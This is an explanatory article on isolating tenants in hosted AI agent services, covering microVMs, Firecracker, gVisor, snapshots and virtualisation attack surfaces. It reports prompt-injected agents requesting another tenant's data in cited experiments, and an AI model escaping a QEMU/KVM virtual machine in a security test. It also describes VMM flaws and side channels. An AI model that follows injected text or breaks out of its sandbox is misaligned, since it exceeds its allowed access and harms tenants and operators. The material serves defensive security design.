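# Isolating each customer's AI workloads with virtual machines, and the limits of separating control plane from data plane

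## What a hosted AI product has to keep apart

A hosted AI product runs on computers that its operator owns or rents, and customers reach it over the internet. Giving every customer separate machines is expensive, so operators commonly put many customers on the same ones. The industry calls each customer a tenant and the arrangement multitenancy. *Enforcing tenant isolation*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, defines tenant isolation as policies and strategies that ensure one tenant cannot reach another's resources.

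Operators of hosted AI products use several kinds of boundary. A virtual machine is a computer made in software, with its own operating system, and one physical machine can run many of them. Private networks limit which machines can exchange traffic. Encrypted volumes make stored data unreadable without a key. Many services also separate the control plane, which creates, configures, authorises and deletes resources, from the data plane, which does the customer's work on the customer's data.

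All of these are older than AI agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading inputs, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. It takes instructions from text, some of it written by strangers, and acts with real permissions. A boundary may protect less when the program behind it is an agent, and how much less depends on the boundary and the threat.

### Two law firms and one document agent

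Suppose two rival law firms, Ashdown and Birch, advise the buyer and the seller of the same company. Both subscribe to the same hosted document agent, which searches a firm's files, compares contracts and drafts documents. Each firm is a tenant and each of its lawyers is a user. Microsoft's *Tenancy models for a multitenant solution* defines tenants the same way when customers are organisations, but notes that a customer whose divisions have different requirements may need several tenants. An associate at Ashdown uploads the seller's draft contract, which Birch wrote. She asks the agent to compare its indemnity clauses with those in Ashdown's past deals and put the differences in a spreadsheet.

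AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* describes a medical assistant that clinics and hospitals share, and the same design works for the law firms with little change. At login, a shared identity service issues the associate a token, a signed record of who she is, which tenant she belongs to and which service tier that tenant pays for. The token belongs only to Ashdown, and later components read the tenant's identity from it.

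The request then opens a session, one continuous run of an agent for one user, with its own state. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* documents AgentCore Runtime, the service that hosts the medical assistant. AgentCore Runtime starts a separate microVM, a stripped-down virtual machine, for each session. By default, it shuts the microVM down after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, whichever comes first, and wipes the memory. Ashdown has the microVM to itself until then, but the physical machine may also be running Birch's sessions.

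An ordinary program called the harness now assembles the context (the text that the model will read), calls the model and routes its tool calls. Platforms differ in where they put the harness. *Tide* (Wu, Liao and Gu, 2026) describes platforms that run it inside the microVM, next to the tools it starts. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began with everything in one container, a lighter enclosure than a virtual machine. According to its *Scaling Managed Agents*, it later moved the harness out of the sandbox, the confined environment in which an agent's commands and generated code run. (Anthropic uses "session" more narrowly, for the log of everything that happened in a run.) In either arrangement, both firms get the same harness program, but the context it assembles here belongs to Ashdown.

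That context, which includes the draft contract and passages from old deals, goes to a model that serves many tenants. *Securing the Agent* (2026) argues that only the context needs isolation, not the model, and that a separate model for each tenant would be costly and impractical at scale. The argument assumes that nobody trains the shared model on one firm's documents. In the medical design, basic-tier tenants share a small model and premium tenants share a larger one.

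The model replies with a short program that extracts the clauses and writes the spreadsheet, and the harness runs it in the sandbox. The sandbox and its working files are Ashdown's, but the permissions available there may not be specific to Ashdown. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code inside the microVM can obtain the credentials of the agent's role, which is the set of permissions the operator assigned to it. In the medical design, all tenants of a tier use the same agent deployment. The deployment's code exchanges the shared role for 15-minute credentials tagged with the tier, tenant and user, and these reach only that tenant's part of the agent's memory. AWS's sample policy requires the tags but does not fix their values, so the separation depends on the deployment's code filling in the right tenant.

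The finished spreadsheet goes into a storage bucket that the whole tier shares, under a path with Ashdown's name in it. When the agent later searches the firm's documents, the search tool adds a filter for the tenant's identifier to each query. The service also writes to a common log, recording the tier, tenant and user in each entry, so the operator can count requests and attribute the cost of model use.

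The virtual machine therefore isolates each customer's session and sandbox. Ashdown and Birch still share the model server, the bucket and the log, where only an identifier keeps them apart, and the shared software has to pass that identifier along correctly every time.

### Per tenant, per user, per session

A hosted AI product can isolate tenants, users or sessions from one another, and it can succeed at one of these while failing at another. Microsoft promises the first two for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant. It says that one company's Copilot cannot see data in another company's tenant, and that Copilot reaches only data the user already has permission to access.

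Law firms need both. If Ashdown hires a lawyer who worked on the sale for Birch, it has to screen her from the matter, a measure that lawyers call an ethical wall. An agent that shows her the deal file breaches the wall even if no data leaves Ashdown's tenant. In July, Harvey (2026), which sells AI to law firms, added enforcement of ethical walls to its product together with Intapp, whose conflict-checking software most of the largest American firms use. Harvey points out that courts can disqualify a whole firm over a breached wall and that clients can sue for malpractice. It also claims that agents disrupt existing controls, which were designed for people opening documents. Harvey has a remedy to sell, but separating tenants does not by itself separate the users within a tenant.

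According to *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), isolating users inside an agent requires a separate context, memory and set of tool responses for each user for as long as the agent runs. The paper concludes that one user's data then cannot affect another user's agent. This isolation is hard to maintain in a law firm, where two associates on one matter work from the same folder. If one of them saves a sentence in a file there, it enters the other's context as soon as her agent opens the file.

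AWS promises isolation for each AgentCore session. It states that the service does not enforce which user a session belongs to, and that the product built on top has to keep that record. AgentCore uses the session identifier to route each request to a microVM. If the document agent's operator attaches the wrong identifier to a request from Birch, the request can reach a microVM that still holds Ashdown's conversation and files, mixing the two firms' data even though the virtual machine has worked as designed.

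### Dedicated, pooled and mixed tenancy

How much infrastructure customers share is both a commercial and a technical decision. In a dedicated deployment, which AWS calls a silo, each tenant gets a full set of infrastructure. This lowers the risk of accidental leakage and prevents one tenant's heavy use from slowing down the others, known as the "noisy neighbour" problem. The operator can also roll out an update to a few tenants at a time. However, Microsoft estimates that infrastructure for 100 tenants will probably cost 100 times as much as for one, and maintenance takes more time as well. Some products may still have to start out dedicated. Microsoft gives the example of cloud software for legal firms, whose customers might insist on it for regulatory reasons.

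A pooled deployment serves every tenant from one set of infrastructure, which costs less and leaves the operator only one system to update. But separation between tenants then typically depends on application code and a tenant identifier in a database. A bad update can also affect every customer, and a large tenant's heavy query can slow everyone else.

Mixed tenancy isolates some customers or some components and shares the rest. Ashdown might pay extra for its own deployment while smaller firms share one, or all firms might use one application with a separate database for each. The operator keeps some of the savings of sharing but has to maintain software that supports both arrangements and track which tenant is where. AWS's *Agent deployment models* applies the same scheme to agents, using the example of a provider that dedicates one agent to each tenant and shares two others among them.

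A pooled product that runs agents can still give every session its own microVM, as the medical assistant does. According to Wu and colleagues, the host must then commit physical memory to each microVM for the life of the task. That memory stays occupied even while the harness is nearly idle, waiting for the model, and after tools have finished. Wu and colleagues' system returns such memory to the host. In a small test of six tasks on three harnesses, it reduced the memory in use by 34 to 45 percent, which gives some idea of how much an ordinary microVM holds unnecessarily.

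### Four adversaries

The older boundaries were designed to guard against other tenants. Someone at Birch, or a criminal who has opened an account, has a valid login and can run code on the same hosts as Ashdown. They can attack the virtual machine from the inside, or send malformed and forged requests in the hope that a shared component mixes up its identifiers.

An outsider without an account can write instructions into a document that an agent may later read. If the agent follows them as if they came from its user, the outsider has carried out a prompt injection. Ordinary work creates opportunities for this, as when the associate at Ashdown uploaded a contract that came from the other side.

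Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, explain how such text can lead an agent to request another tenant's data. Many services let the caller name the tenant whose data it wants, then check that the caller is entitled to that tenant's data. Suppose a litigation-support contractor works for both firms under one login. Text in an Ashdown file can induce her agent to request Birch's documents, and the check passes because she is entitled to both firms' data. Baig and colleagues tested the check with tasks that gave agents a plausible pretext to ask for another tenant's data. The agents did so in 26 of 41 trials, and the check, working correctly, let all 26 requests through. Their threat model therefore assumes that the adversary fully controls the agent's behaviour, and requires the isolation to hold even then.

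The agent can also do damage without an attacker. It may misread the request, overwrite the wrong folder, or finish the job in a way its user would have forbidden. Testing is of limited help because a model can respond differently to identical inputs. Baig and colleagues observe that a series of clean trials puts an upper limit on the failure rate but does not rule failure out. Anthropic had a similar problem with permissions. Narrowing what a credential allows still assumes something about what Claude can't do with the permissions that remain, so the company preferred to keep credentials out of the sandbox's reach.

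The people who run the service administer the hosts and can search a log that covers both firms. In Anthropic's early design, for example, an engineer who wanted to know why a session had hung had to open a shell inside its container. Because the container often held user data, Anthropic says it was essentially unable to debug. The company apparently held back from opening these shells, but the design still put customers' documents one command away from its engineers. Under such a design, Ashdown would have had only the operator's word that nobody looked at its documents.

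### How agents differ from earlier hosted programs

Cloud companies ran other people's code long before agents existed, but a person had usually written that code and could review it before it ran. An agent writes a program and runs it seconds later. AWS's *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* announces a service built for products that execute code the application's developer did not write, including AI coding assistants. The loss of review matters as much for requests as for code. Baig and colleagues note that a conventional program's source code determines its requests, so an adversary who wants different ones has to change the code or steal a credential. An agent's requests depend on whatever is in its context.

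Agents also run longer than the typical cloud function, which handles a single request or event. AWS lets its new microVMs run for up to eight hours and keeps memory, disk and running processes intact while the user is away. Wu and colleagues describe users who launch many tasks at once and leave each to work for hours. An instruction that an agent picks up from a bad document can still be in its context six hours later, with no user watching.

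Above all, agents have permissions. Ashdown pays for the document agent because it can open the firm's files and act on them for the associate, so anyone who takes control of it can do the same without breaking out of the virtual machine. For AgentCore, AWS accordingly takes responsibility for isolating the microVM and makes the company that builds the document agent responsible for setting the agent's permissions, matching sessions to users and preventing prompt injection.

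## Virtual machines and microVMs as the boundary between tenants

AWS's promise to isolate each session depends on the processor. Ashdown's and Birch's sessions may run on the same chip and keep their data in the same memory modules. A virtual machine separates them with features that Intel and AMD began building into their processors in the mid-2000s. These features work the same way whether the program inside is a web server or an agent that has just read a hostile document.

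### How a processor confines a guest

The kernel is the core of an operating system, which allocates memory to programs and controls the disk and network card. Ordinary programs can't do either, because the processor runs them in an unprivileged mode. A program that needs a file makes a system call, which switches the processor into the kernel's code.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, the guest kernel, which has to manage memory and devices. Giving it control of the host's real memory and devices would put every other tenant on the host at risk, so processors have an additional guest mode. The guest kernel and its programs run directly on the processor in this mode, at close to full speed, but certain actions trigger an exit, in which the processor leaves guest mode and runs the hypervisor, the software that keeps guests apart. On Linux hosts the hypervisor is usually KVM, which is part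 of the host's kernel. A separate host program, the virtual machine monitor (VMM), sets up each virtual machine and emulates its devices.

Suppose a program in Ashdown's sandbox saves a file to the virtual disk:

1. The program makes a system call to the guest kernel, as on any computer. The host plays no part in this.
2. The guest kernel prepares the data in its memory and writes to the address where its disk controller appears to be.
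3. That address belongs to an emulated device, so the processor saves the guest's registers, leaves guest mode and resumes KVM.
4. KVM passes the request to the VMM, which writes the data to the file or volume that serves as Ashdown's disk.
5. KVM restores the registers and switches the processor back into guest mode, where the guest kernel carries on.

The hypervisor sets in advance which actions cause an exit and where the processor continues afterwards, and the guest cannot change either. Apart from leaks through shared hardware, hostile code in the guest can reach the host only through the code that handles exits and emulates devices.

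### One memory access through two page tables

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical addresses with a page table that the kernel maintains. A page is the unit of translation, usually 4 KB. In a virtual machine, the guest kernel still maintains a page table, but its entries lead only to guest-physical addresses, the addresses of the memory that the virtual machine appears to have. The processor translates these into real physical addresses with a second table, which belongs to the hypervisor and which the guest cannot access. This second step is called second-level address translation. Intel calls the second table the extended page table, and AMD calls it the nested page table.

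Suppose Ashdown and Birch each have a virtual machine with 1 GB of memory, divided into 262,144 pages numbered from 0. In Ashdown's virtual machine, the program that extracts the clauses reads byte 200 of its virtual page 5,000.

1. The processor looks up virtual page 5,000 in the guest kernel's table and finds guest page 300.
2. It looks up guest page 300 in the hypervisor's table for Ashdown's virtual machine and finds physical page 9,120,000.
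3. It reads byte 200 of physical page 9,120,000.

Birch's virtual machine also has a guest page 300, but its own second table maps that page to a different part of physical memory. Suppose an attacker at Birch takes over the guest kernel and learns that Ashdown's physical page is number 9,120,000. He can write that number into his guest's page table, but the processor will treat it as a guest page number, find no such page in the second table and exit to the hypervisor. Every number he writes goes through the second table, which holds only pages that the hypervisor assigned to Birch.

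Most exits of this kind are harmless. Hosts commonly assign physical memory to a page only when a guest first accesses it, so the hypervisor may supply the memory and let the guest continue. The addresses of emulated devices also have no entry in the second table, so a write to the virtual disk controller triggers an exit.

The second table makes translation slower. On many servers each table is a tree with four levels, so without virtualisation the processor needs up to four reads to translate an address. In a virtual machine, each level of the guest's table is at a guest-physical address, which takes four reads of the second table to translate. Reading the guest's entry takes one more, so the four levels take 20 reads. Translating the resulting guest-physical address takes another four, for a total of 24. The processor caches recent translations, so it seldom needs all of these reads. Hosts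 also use larger pages of 2 MB, which reduce the number of reads and let the cache cover more memory.

### Containers and gVisor

A container is a group of ordinary processes, and the host's kernel restricts what they can see of the machine. As *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes, Linux uses namespaces to give each container its own list of processes and network interfaces, control groups to cap its memory and processor time, and a filter to block selected system calls. All containers on the host still share one kernel and call it directly, so a flaw in any system call that the filter permits can expose every tenant on the machine.

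Operators therefore have to trade security against compatibility, because blocking more system calls protects the kernel better but breaks more software. A trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, but an analysis cited by Agache and colleagues found that a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, plus 52 variants of ioctl, a call for controlling devices. Agents make the choice harder because they may install packages or write programs that nobody anticipated when setting the filter.

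A virtual machine avoids this trade-off. Its guest kernel can offer every system call because the host treats that kernel as untrusted, and a program that takes over the guest kernel controls only its own virtual machine. The host kernel is still part of the boundary, because it includes KVM and handles the VMM's system calls, but the guest can reach much less of it. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that only 3 percent of kernel bugs are in frequently used code, and in their experience that code is mostly the code a VMM uses.

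Google's gVisor keeps the container but puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary unprivileged program, between it and the host's kernel. gVisor intercepts the container's system calls and handles much of the work itself, so it needs a narrower set of host calls than the container would. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documents the version for Google's hosted Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. Each sandbox there has its own gVisor kernel, and applications need no changes. Tenants still share the host's kernel, but to reach it an attacker has to defeat gVisor and then find a flaw in the host calls that remain. Interception slows down programs that make many system calls, but gVisor can run on machines that do not offer hardware virtualisation.

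Lambda, AWS's service for running short functions on demand, originally used virtual machines to separate customers and containers to separate each customer's functions. According to Agache and colleagues, AWS disliked both the trade-off that containers imposed and the difficulty of packing work efficiently into virtual machines of fixed size. From 2018, it moved Lambda to one microVM per function instance. Docker has now come to a similar view about agents. Its president said in September that containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand", according to Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026). He was announcing a microVM product, but the statement is still notable because Docker made containers popular.

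### Firecracker

Virtual machines had their own drawback, a large VMM. QEMU, the usual choice on Linux, had more than 1.4 million lines of code and supported over 40 emulated devices. A hostile guest can send malformed input to any device its virtual machine has. AWS kept KVM and replaced QEMU with Firecracker, which had about 50,000 lines when Agache and colleagues described it. AWS wrote Firecracker in Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors, starting with Google's VMM for Chrome OS and mainly removing parts.

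In 2020 a Firecracker microVM had a disk, a network card, a serial port and part of a keyboard controller. It had no USB, graphics or BIOS, and could not boot Windows without significant changes. The disk deliberately provides only numbered blocks, on which the guest maintains its own file system, because access to the host's file system would have exposed a large and complex part of the host's kernel. Firecracker has since gained a few devices, including a source of random numbers and memory that the host can add while the guest runs.

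Each microVM has its own Firecracker process, an ordinary host process that an operator can see in the process list and kill to shut the microVM down. A hostile guest might still find a bug in Firecracker and run code in that process, so AWS built an outer jail around it. Before the guest starts, a program called the jailer gives the Firecracker process a nearly empty directory, its own process list and network, and reduced privileges. It also limits the process to 24 system calls, with checks on their arguments, and 30 ioctl operations, most of them for KVM. The same techniques confine containers, but they work better here because the filter only has to allow what one known program needs, while a container's filter has to allow for whatever the customer or the agent decides to run.

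Firecracker also lets the operator limit the operations and bytes per second on each of a guest's disk and network devices. The limiter is a token bucket, which refills at a fixed rate up to a maximum. Each operation uses tokens and has to wait if there are none left, so a guest that has been quiet can briefly exceed its average rate. AWS uses the limits to keep busy microVMs from slowing down their neighbours and to reserve capacity for the control plane. An agent stuck in a loop downloading the same file then uses up only its own allowance.

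According to Agache and colleagues, a microVM reached application code in less than 125 milliseconds, one host could create up to 150 microVMs per second, and each needed less than 5 MB beyond the guest's own memory. When they started 1,000 microVMs, 50 at a time, 99 percent of the preconfigured ones booted within 146 milliseconds. These results depended on a stripped-down guest kernel. Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 milliseconds, and a network interface, which the tests left out, added about 20.

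Creation speed mattered because Lambda kept a few booted microVMs in reserve, and the reserve has to equal the creation rate multiplied by the creation time. An operator that starts 80 sessions per second needs ten microVMs in reserve if each takes 125 milliseconds to create, and 400 if each takes five seconds.

Independent, current measurements of microVM performance are hard to find. Kubernetes' *Firecracker Sandbox*, an example configuration for running agents, gives a start-up time of roughly 125 milliseconds without a test to support it. Browserbase, which sells hosted browsers for agents, lists a start-up time of about 125 milliseconds, memory overhead under 5 MB and a creation rate of 150 microVMs per second. These figures probably come from AWS's original ones. Docker claims that its cloud sandboxes start in the low hundreds of milliseconds, with the agent's configuration and security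 policy already in place. Docker's figure is not directly comparable with the 2020 tests, which measured only the time until the guest's first program started, because an agent session also has to load a harness.

The simple devices slowed guests' disk and network access. In the 2020 tests, a Firecracker guest completed about 13,000 small disk reads per second on hardware capable of 340,000, and its network traffic reached about 15 gigabits per second, compared with 44 for the host. Agache and colleagues expected to improve both. An agent that mostly waits for the model will rarely reach these limits, though a search through thousands of small files might.

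### The memory of 1,000 sessions

Suppose the document agent's operator runs 1,000 sessions on one host, each in its own virtual machine. Agache and colleagues measured a memory overhead per virtual machine of about 3 MB for Firecracker, 13 MB for Intel's Cloud Hypervisor and 131 MB for QEMU, which comes to about 3, 13 and 131 GB for 1,000 sessions. QEMU's overhead would use about a third of the 384 GB of memory in their test machine.

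Lambda's smallest functions had 128 MB each, or 128 GB for 1,000, and QEMU's overhead would have doubled that. If each agent session gets 2 GB instead, the total for 1,000 sessions is 2,000 GB. Firecracker's overhead is then 0.15 percent of the guests' memory, and QEMU's is less than 7 percent. For agents, the choice of VMM affects memory use much less than the share of those 2,000 GB that the host must actually supply.

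The host has to supply only the pages that guests touch. Assume that 1,000 sessions use an average of 800 MB each, or 800 GB in total, with a standard deviation of 400 MB per session. If the sessions vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is 400 MB times the square root of 1,000, or about 12.6 GB. About 847 GB would then be enough 99.99 percent of the time, which Agache and colleagues mention as a possible target. If all the sessions rose and fell together, the standard deviation of the total would be 400 GB, and the host would need close to the full 2,000 GB to meet the same target.

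Selling more capacity than the host has is a statistical bet, according to Agache and colleagues. AWS ran Lambda while promising up to ten times the available processor and memory capacity, and tested ratios above 20. But Agache and colleagues warn that workloads from one application, and to some extent from one customer or industry, behave like a single workload. The document agent's sessions share both an application and an industry. Lawyers at both firms start work at about the same time, and on a shared deal they also face the same closing date. The operator can reduce the risk by mixing these sessions with unrelated work.

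Agent sessions also hold on to memory after a tool exits, and Wu and colleagues explain why the usual remedies work badly. The host can write the guest's idle pages to disk, but it cannot distinguish the memory of a waiting harness, which the harness will need again, from what a finished tool left behind. The host can also shrink the guest's memory, but a size that suits a waiting harness may be too small for the next tool, which the model chooses only at run time. Harness and tool memory also often share a single 2 MB page. If the host splits the page to release the tool's part, address translation becomes slower for the rest.

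The harness, however, can detect when it is waiting and when a tool has finished. Wu and colleagues use this information in Tide, which gives separate areas of guest memory, made up of whole 2 MB pages, to the harness and to each substantial tool run. A small program in the guest starts the tools and forwards requests to the model. When a tool's processes have exited, the guest reports the tool's area to the hypervisor, which discards the contents. During a long wait for the model, the hypervisor can also write the harness's area to disk and start reading it back once the model has finished reasoning. The guest keeps its full size throughout, so the next tool can use as much memory as before.

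The saving of 34 to 45 percent was measured by replaying recorded runs, one for each combination of task and harness, and the runs took 1 to 5 percent longer. The saving covers only the memory that sessions used beyond what they held at the start. If 200 of the 800 MB in the example were already in use then, Tide would save 34 to 45 percent of the other 600 MB, and the average total for 1,000 sessions would fall from 800 GB to between 528 and 595 GB.

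Tide also adds a channel from guest to host, and a hostile guest could send false reports through it. The hypervisor looks up the reported pages in its own translation tables for that guest, so a false report should damage only the guest that sent it, provided the hypervisor checks the reports correctly.

### Starting from a snapshot

Providers can avoid booting each virtual machine. They boot one, start the application in it and save a snapshot of its memory, disk and processor state. New virtual machines resume from that snapshot. When an operator uploads an application to Lambda MicroVMs, AWS builds and starts it, takes a Firecracker snapshot, and launches all later microVMs from the snapshot. In AWS's demonstration, a small web application was already running when the launch completed.

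Many clones can start from a single snapshot. In one common design, the host maps the snapshot file into each clone's memory. When a clone writes to a page, the host's kernel first makes a private copy of that page, which keeps Ashdown's writes out of Birch's clone. This design could also save memory, since clones can share the pages that none of them has changed. However, *Aquifer* (2026), a study of how to store and share snapshots, examined nine function snapshots and found that restored microVMs wrote to almost every page they touched. Snapshots save time at the start of a session, but they may therefore save little memory once it is under way.

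Cloning also copies things that should be unique. Computers usually produce random numbers with a generator, a program that calculates a long sequence from a starting value called the seed. If the application seeds its generator before the snapshot, every clone continues the same sequence. Python's standard random module, for example, seeds itself when a program loads it, and a harness may well load it at start-up. Ashdown's and Birch's harnesses could then give their sessions the same "random" identifier, and a service that finds sessions by identifier could mix them up.

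Secret keys are a more serious problem. If the image contains a key, or the seed for generating one, every tenant's clone contains it too. An attacker with an account can read it from the memory of their own virtual machine, without crossing any boundary, and then use it against other tenants. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) presents two interfaces to address this. One lets a program mark memory to be wiped before the snapshot, so that the secrets in it are not saved. The other, VmGenId, lets a guest detect that it has started from a snapshot.

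FOSDEM's *#SNAPSAFETY* (2024), the slides from an AWS talk at an open-source conference, explains how VmGenId works. The VMM emulates a small device that holds a random 128-bit number and changes the number every time the virtual machine resumes from a snapshot. The guest's Linux kernel then receives a notification and reseeds its random number generator. The slides describe this as "slightly racy" because a program can draw a number after the guest resumes but before the kernel reseeds. The kernel's generator also mixes in timing and hardware values, so clones are unlikely to get identical output from it. Generators inside applications often lack this protection, and two clones can return identical streams of supposedly random bits, according to the talk's abstract, FOSDEM's *#snapsafety*.

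Reseeding therefore has to happen in many separate programs. Brooker (2022), an AWS engineer, wrote that his team was working with the developers of Linux, Java and the encryption library OpenSSL to make their common generators reseed after cloning. Generators that read random numbers directly from the processor are unaffected. Cloning also disrupts network connections, because a clone inherits the record of a connection that the other end may have closed long ago. Brooker's remedy is to open new ones. For Lambda MicroVMs, AWS leaves part of this work to the operator. It tells developers to create identifiers, secrets and random values only after a microVM has started, and provides a hook that runs their code at that moment to replace anything created earlier.

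### What providers run now

Even a strong boundary separates two law firms only if their requests run in different virtual machines. As Agache and colleagues described Lambda, each microVM belonged to one function of one AWS customer and handled many requests, one after another, for up to 12 hours. If one request changed a variable in the program, the variable kept its new value for the next request. The document agent's operator counts as a single AWS customer. If it had served both firms with one function, Ashdown's request and then Birch's could have run in the same microVM, and any text left in memory after Ashdown's request would still have been there during Birch's.

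Newer services let operators isolate a single session or sandbox. The developer news site InfoQ (2026) compared several of them when AWS introduced Lambda MicroVMs in June. AWS followed in November with Nitro Sandboxes, which put a virtual machine boundary around individual containers, Kubernetes pods (groups of containers that run together) or tasks in AWS's own container service.

| Service | Boundary | Unit isolated | Lifetime | Erased at the end |
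|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Lambda MicroVMs | Firecracker microVM | One user or session | Up to 8 hours of running time | Not specified; suspension saves memory and disk |
| AWS Bedrock AgentCore Runtime | MicroVM | One user session | Up to 8 hours | The microVM and its memory; files can survive if the operator keeps them |
| AWS Nitro Sandboxes | MicroVM on AWS's Nitro hypervisor | One container, pod or task | Not specified | Not specified |
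| Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions | Microsoft's Hyper-V | One session | Not specified | Not specified |
| GKE Agent Sandbox | gVisor, or a virtual machine through Kata | One pod | Until deletion, in the Kubernetes example | Not specified |
| Cloudflare Sandboxes | Container; V8 isolates for lighter work | One sandbox | Not specified | Not specified |

The same product can offer different isolation boundaries. InfoQ describes GKE Agent Sandbox as using gVisor, but The Stack, a technology news site, reports that it also supports Kata, which runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. AgentCore has a second option that runs agents on larger AWS machines in the operator's own account. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* notes that this option has a different security and encryption model from the microVM service. A law firm therefore cannot learn how its sessions are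 separated from Birch's just by asking whether its supplier uses AgentCore.

Cloudflare's V8 isolates are the lightest of these boundaries. V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, can keep many customers' programs apart inside a single process. Agache and colleagues rejected this kind of isolation for Lambda because it could not run arbitrary Linux programs, and they warned that it compromised on resistance to side-channel attacks. It could suit a short script that an agent writes in JavaScript, but not an agent that needs to install Linux software.

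The operator has to decide how many sessions go into each pod. If the document agent handles both firms' sessions in one pod, a microVM around the pod protects the host and the neighbouring pods but does not separate Ashdown from Birch. Cross (2026) notes in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* that an agent inside a Nitro Sandbox can still make unauthorised outbound connections unless network rules prevent them. Cross also claims that the sandbox contains prompt injection, but this is true only of code that tries to break out of the sandbox.

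Among these services, AgentCore makes the clearest promise about erasure by committing to wipe memory. However, AWS's *Host agent or tools with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* notes that the service can also keep the agent's files and installed packages when a session stops, so the user can continue later. If a hostile document led the agent to save an instruction in one of those files, the resumed session may read it again. Suspending a Lambda MicroVM keeps even more, because it also saves the memory, including any conversation and documents the agent had loaded. The operator has to delete the spreadsheet in the shared storage bucket and the entries in the common log separately, because they were never inside the microVM.

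## How far the virtual machine boundary can be trusted

A virtual machine is supposed to stop even an attacker who controls its kernel from reading or changing anything outside it, except through requests the host is set up to answer, such as writing to the virtual disk or sending traffic through the virtual network card. If the document agent's operator lets Ashdown's sandbox reach the shared storage bucket, hostile code in the sandbox can use that access without breaking the boundary. The boundary also doesn't guarantee speed, so a busy guest may still slow down its neighbours.

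It is reasonable to assume that an attacker controls the guest kernel. Agents often have administrator rights in their sandboxes so that they can install packages, and anyone who can direct an agent then has the same rights.

### What the boundary depends on

The claim holds only if several parts of the host work correctly.

| Component | What it has to do | What a flaw could allow |
|---|---|---|
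| Processor | Apply the second page table to every memory access by a guest, and keep one tenant from inferring another's data | Reading data that belongs to the host or another guest |
| Firmware | Start the host with safe settings and correct known faults in the processor | The same leaks, or control of the host from below the hypervisor |
| Hypervisor | Fill in the second page tables and handle exits | Control of the host's kernel, and with it every guest |
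| VMM | Set up the virtual machine and handle its requests | Control of one host process, possibly inside a jail |
| Device code | Interpret whatever the guest sends to its disk and network card | Usually the same as a flaw in the VMM, which contains most of this code |

Firmware is the software built into hardware. It includes microcode, which controls how the processor carries out some instructions and which the manufacturer can update. Providers can also move some components off the processors that run customers' work. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, does this with the code for virtual disks and networks. Confidential virtual machines encrypt their memory, which reduces how much they depend on the host's software, but they still depend on the processor.

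A software flaw in one of these components can let a guest act on the host, for example by running code there or changing another tenant's files. A side channel only leaks information, letting a guest that stays confined infer other tenants' data from how the shared hardware behaves. Developers can usually patch a software flaw, but side channels come from the techniques that make processors fast, so the remedies often reduce speed or capacity.

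### Flaws that let a guest act on the host

Many software flaws begin with a missing check. For example, a VMM might set aside a 4 KB buffer in its own memory for a disk request and then receive 6 KB from the guest. If it does not check the length, the last 2 KB overwrite whatever is next to the buffer, and a skilled attacker may be able to choose those bytes so that the VMM runs the attacker's code. Firecracker is written in Rust, which prevents most errors of this kind, but Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) note in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* that earlier versions of Firecracker had security flaws.

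An attacker who takes over Firecracker is still confined by its jail and needs a second flaw, in the host's kernel, to reach other tenants. A flaw in KVM is more dangerous because KVM is part of that kernel, so that flaw alone could be enough.

Products differ in how much of the host's kernel a captured VMM can reach. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five sandboxes for AI-generated code on one server. E2B, which uses Firecracker, limited the Firecracker process to 55 system calls, more than the 24 that AWS reported in 2020. The process used only 13 of the 55, both in a trivial test and when the guest loaded Python's data-analysis libraries. gVisor's own filter allowed 84 system calls, of which gVisor used up to 41. Microsandbox, another microVM product, had no filter on its VMM, so an attacker who took over the VMM could try any system call open to an ordinary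 host process.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also listed 14 kernel features that past exploits had used and checked which ones sandboxed code could reach. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 each in Microsandbox and a container product, and 12 in Arrakis, a third microVM product. These counts probably understate the value of a virtual machine, because code that exploits such a feature in a microVM will usually take over only the guest's kernel.

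A lack of published vulnerabilities can also be misleading. Libkrun, the VMM in Microsandbox, had none, but Andronchik and Lokhmakhov found no academic study of it and no fuzzing by its developers, so they treat its security as unmeasured. Fuzzing automatically feeds a program malformed input to look for crashes. None of the three microVM products had an engine with continuous public fuzzing.

The products differed most in how quickly they adopted fixes. When researchers coordinated the disclosure of a flaw with the underlying engine's developers, the developers typically had a fix ready on the day the flaw became public. Products then took from zero to more than 471 days to move to a newer version. Operators who installed E2B on their own machines got, by default, a Firecracker version that E2B had not changed for 399 days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov could not determine which version E2B's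 hosted service ran. An old version does not necessarily contain a serious flaw. The study also assumed a single operator running untrusted code on its own machines and left out attacks between tenants. But an escape through the VMM starts the same way in both cases, so a law firm would learn more by asking its supplier how soon it installs fixes than by asking which VMM it uses.

Delays may matter more as AI models get better at finding flaws. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, August 2026) reports that an OpenAI model specialised in cybersecurity broke out of an ordinary QEMU/KVM virtual machine on Dinaburg's development computer, in a test for the security firm Trail of Bits. That was probably a much easier target than a cloud microVM, because QEMU is far larger than Firecracker and Dinaburg had switched off the computer's protections against processor side channels. The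 test does not show that the same model could escape from Lambda. However, Firecracker also relies on KVM, and an attacker with such a model no longer needs to be a specialist to search KVM for flaws.

### Leaks through the processor

AWS gives a simple example of a side channel. A program checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to fail. If the password has eight lower-case letters, an attacker who can measure that difference can find it in at most 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion.

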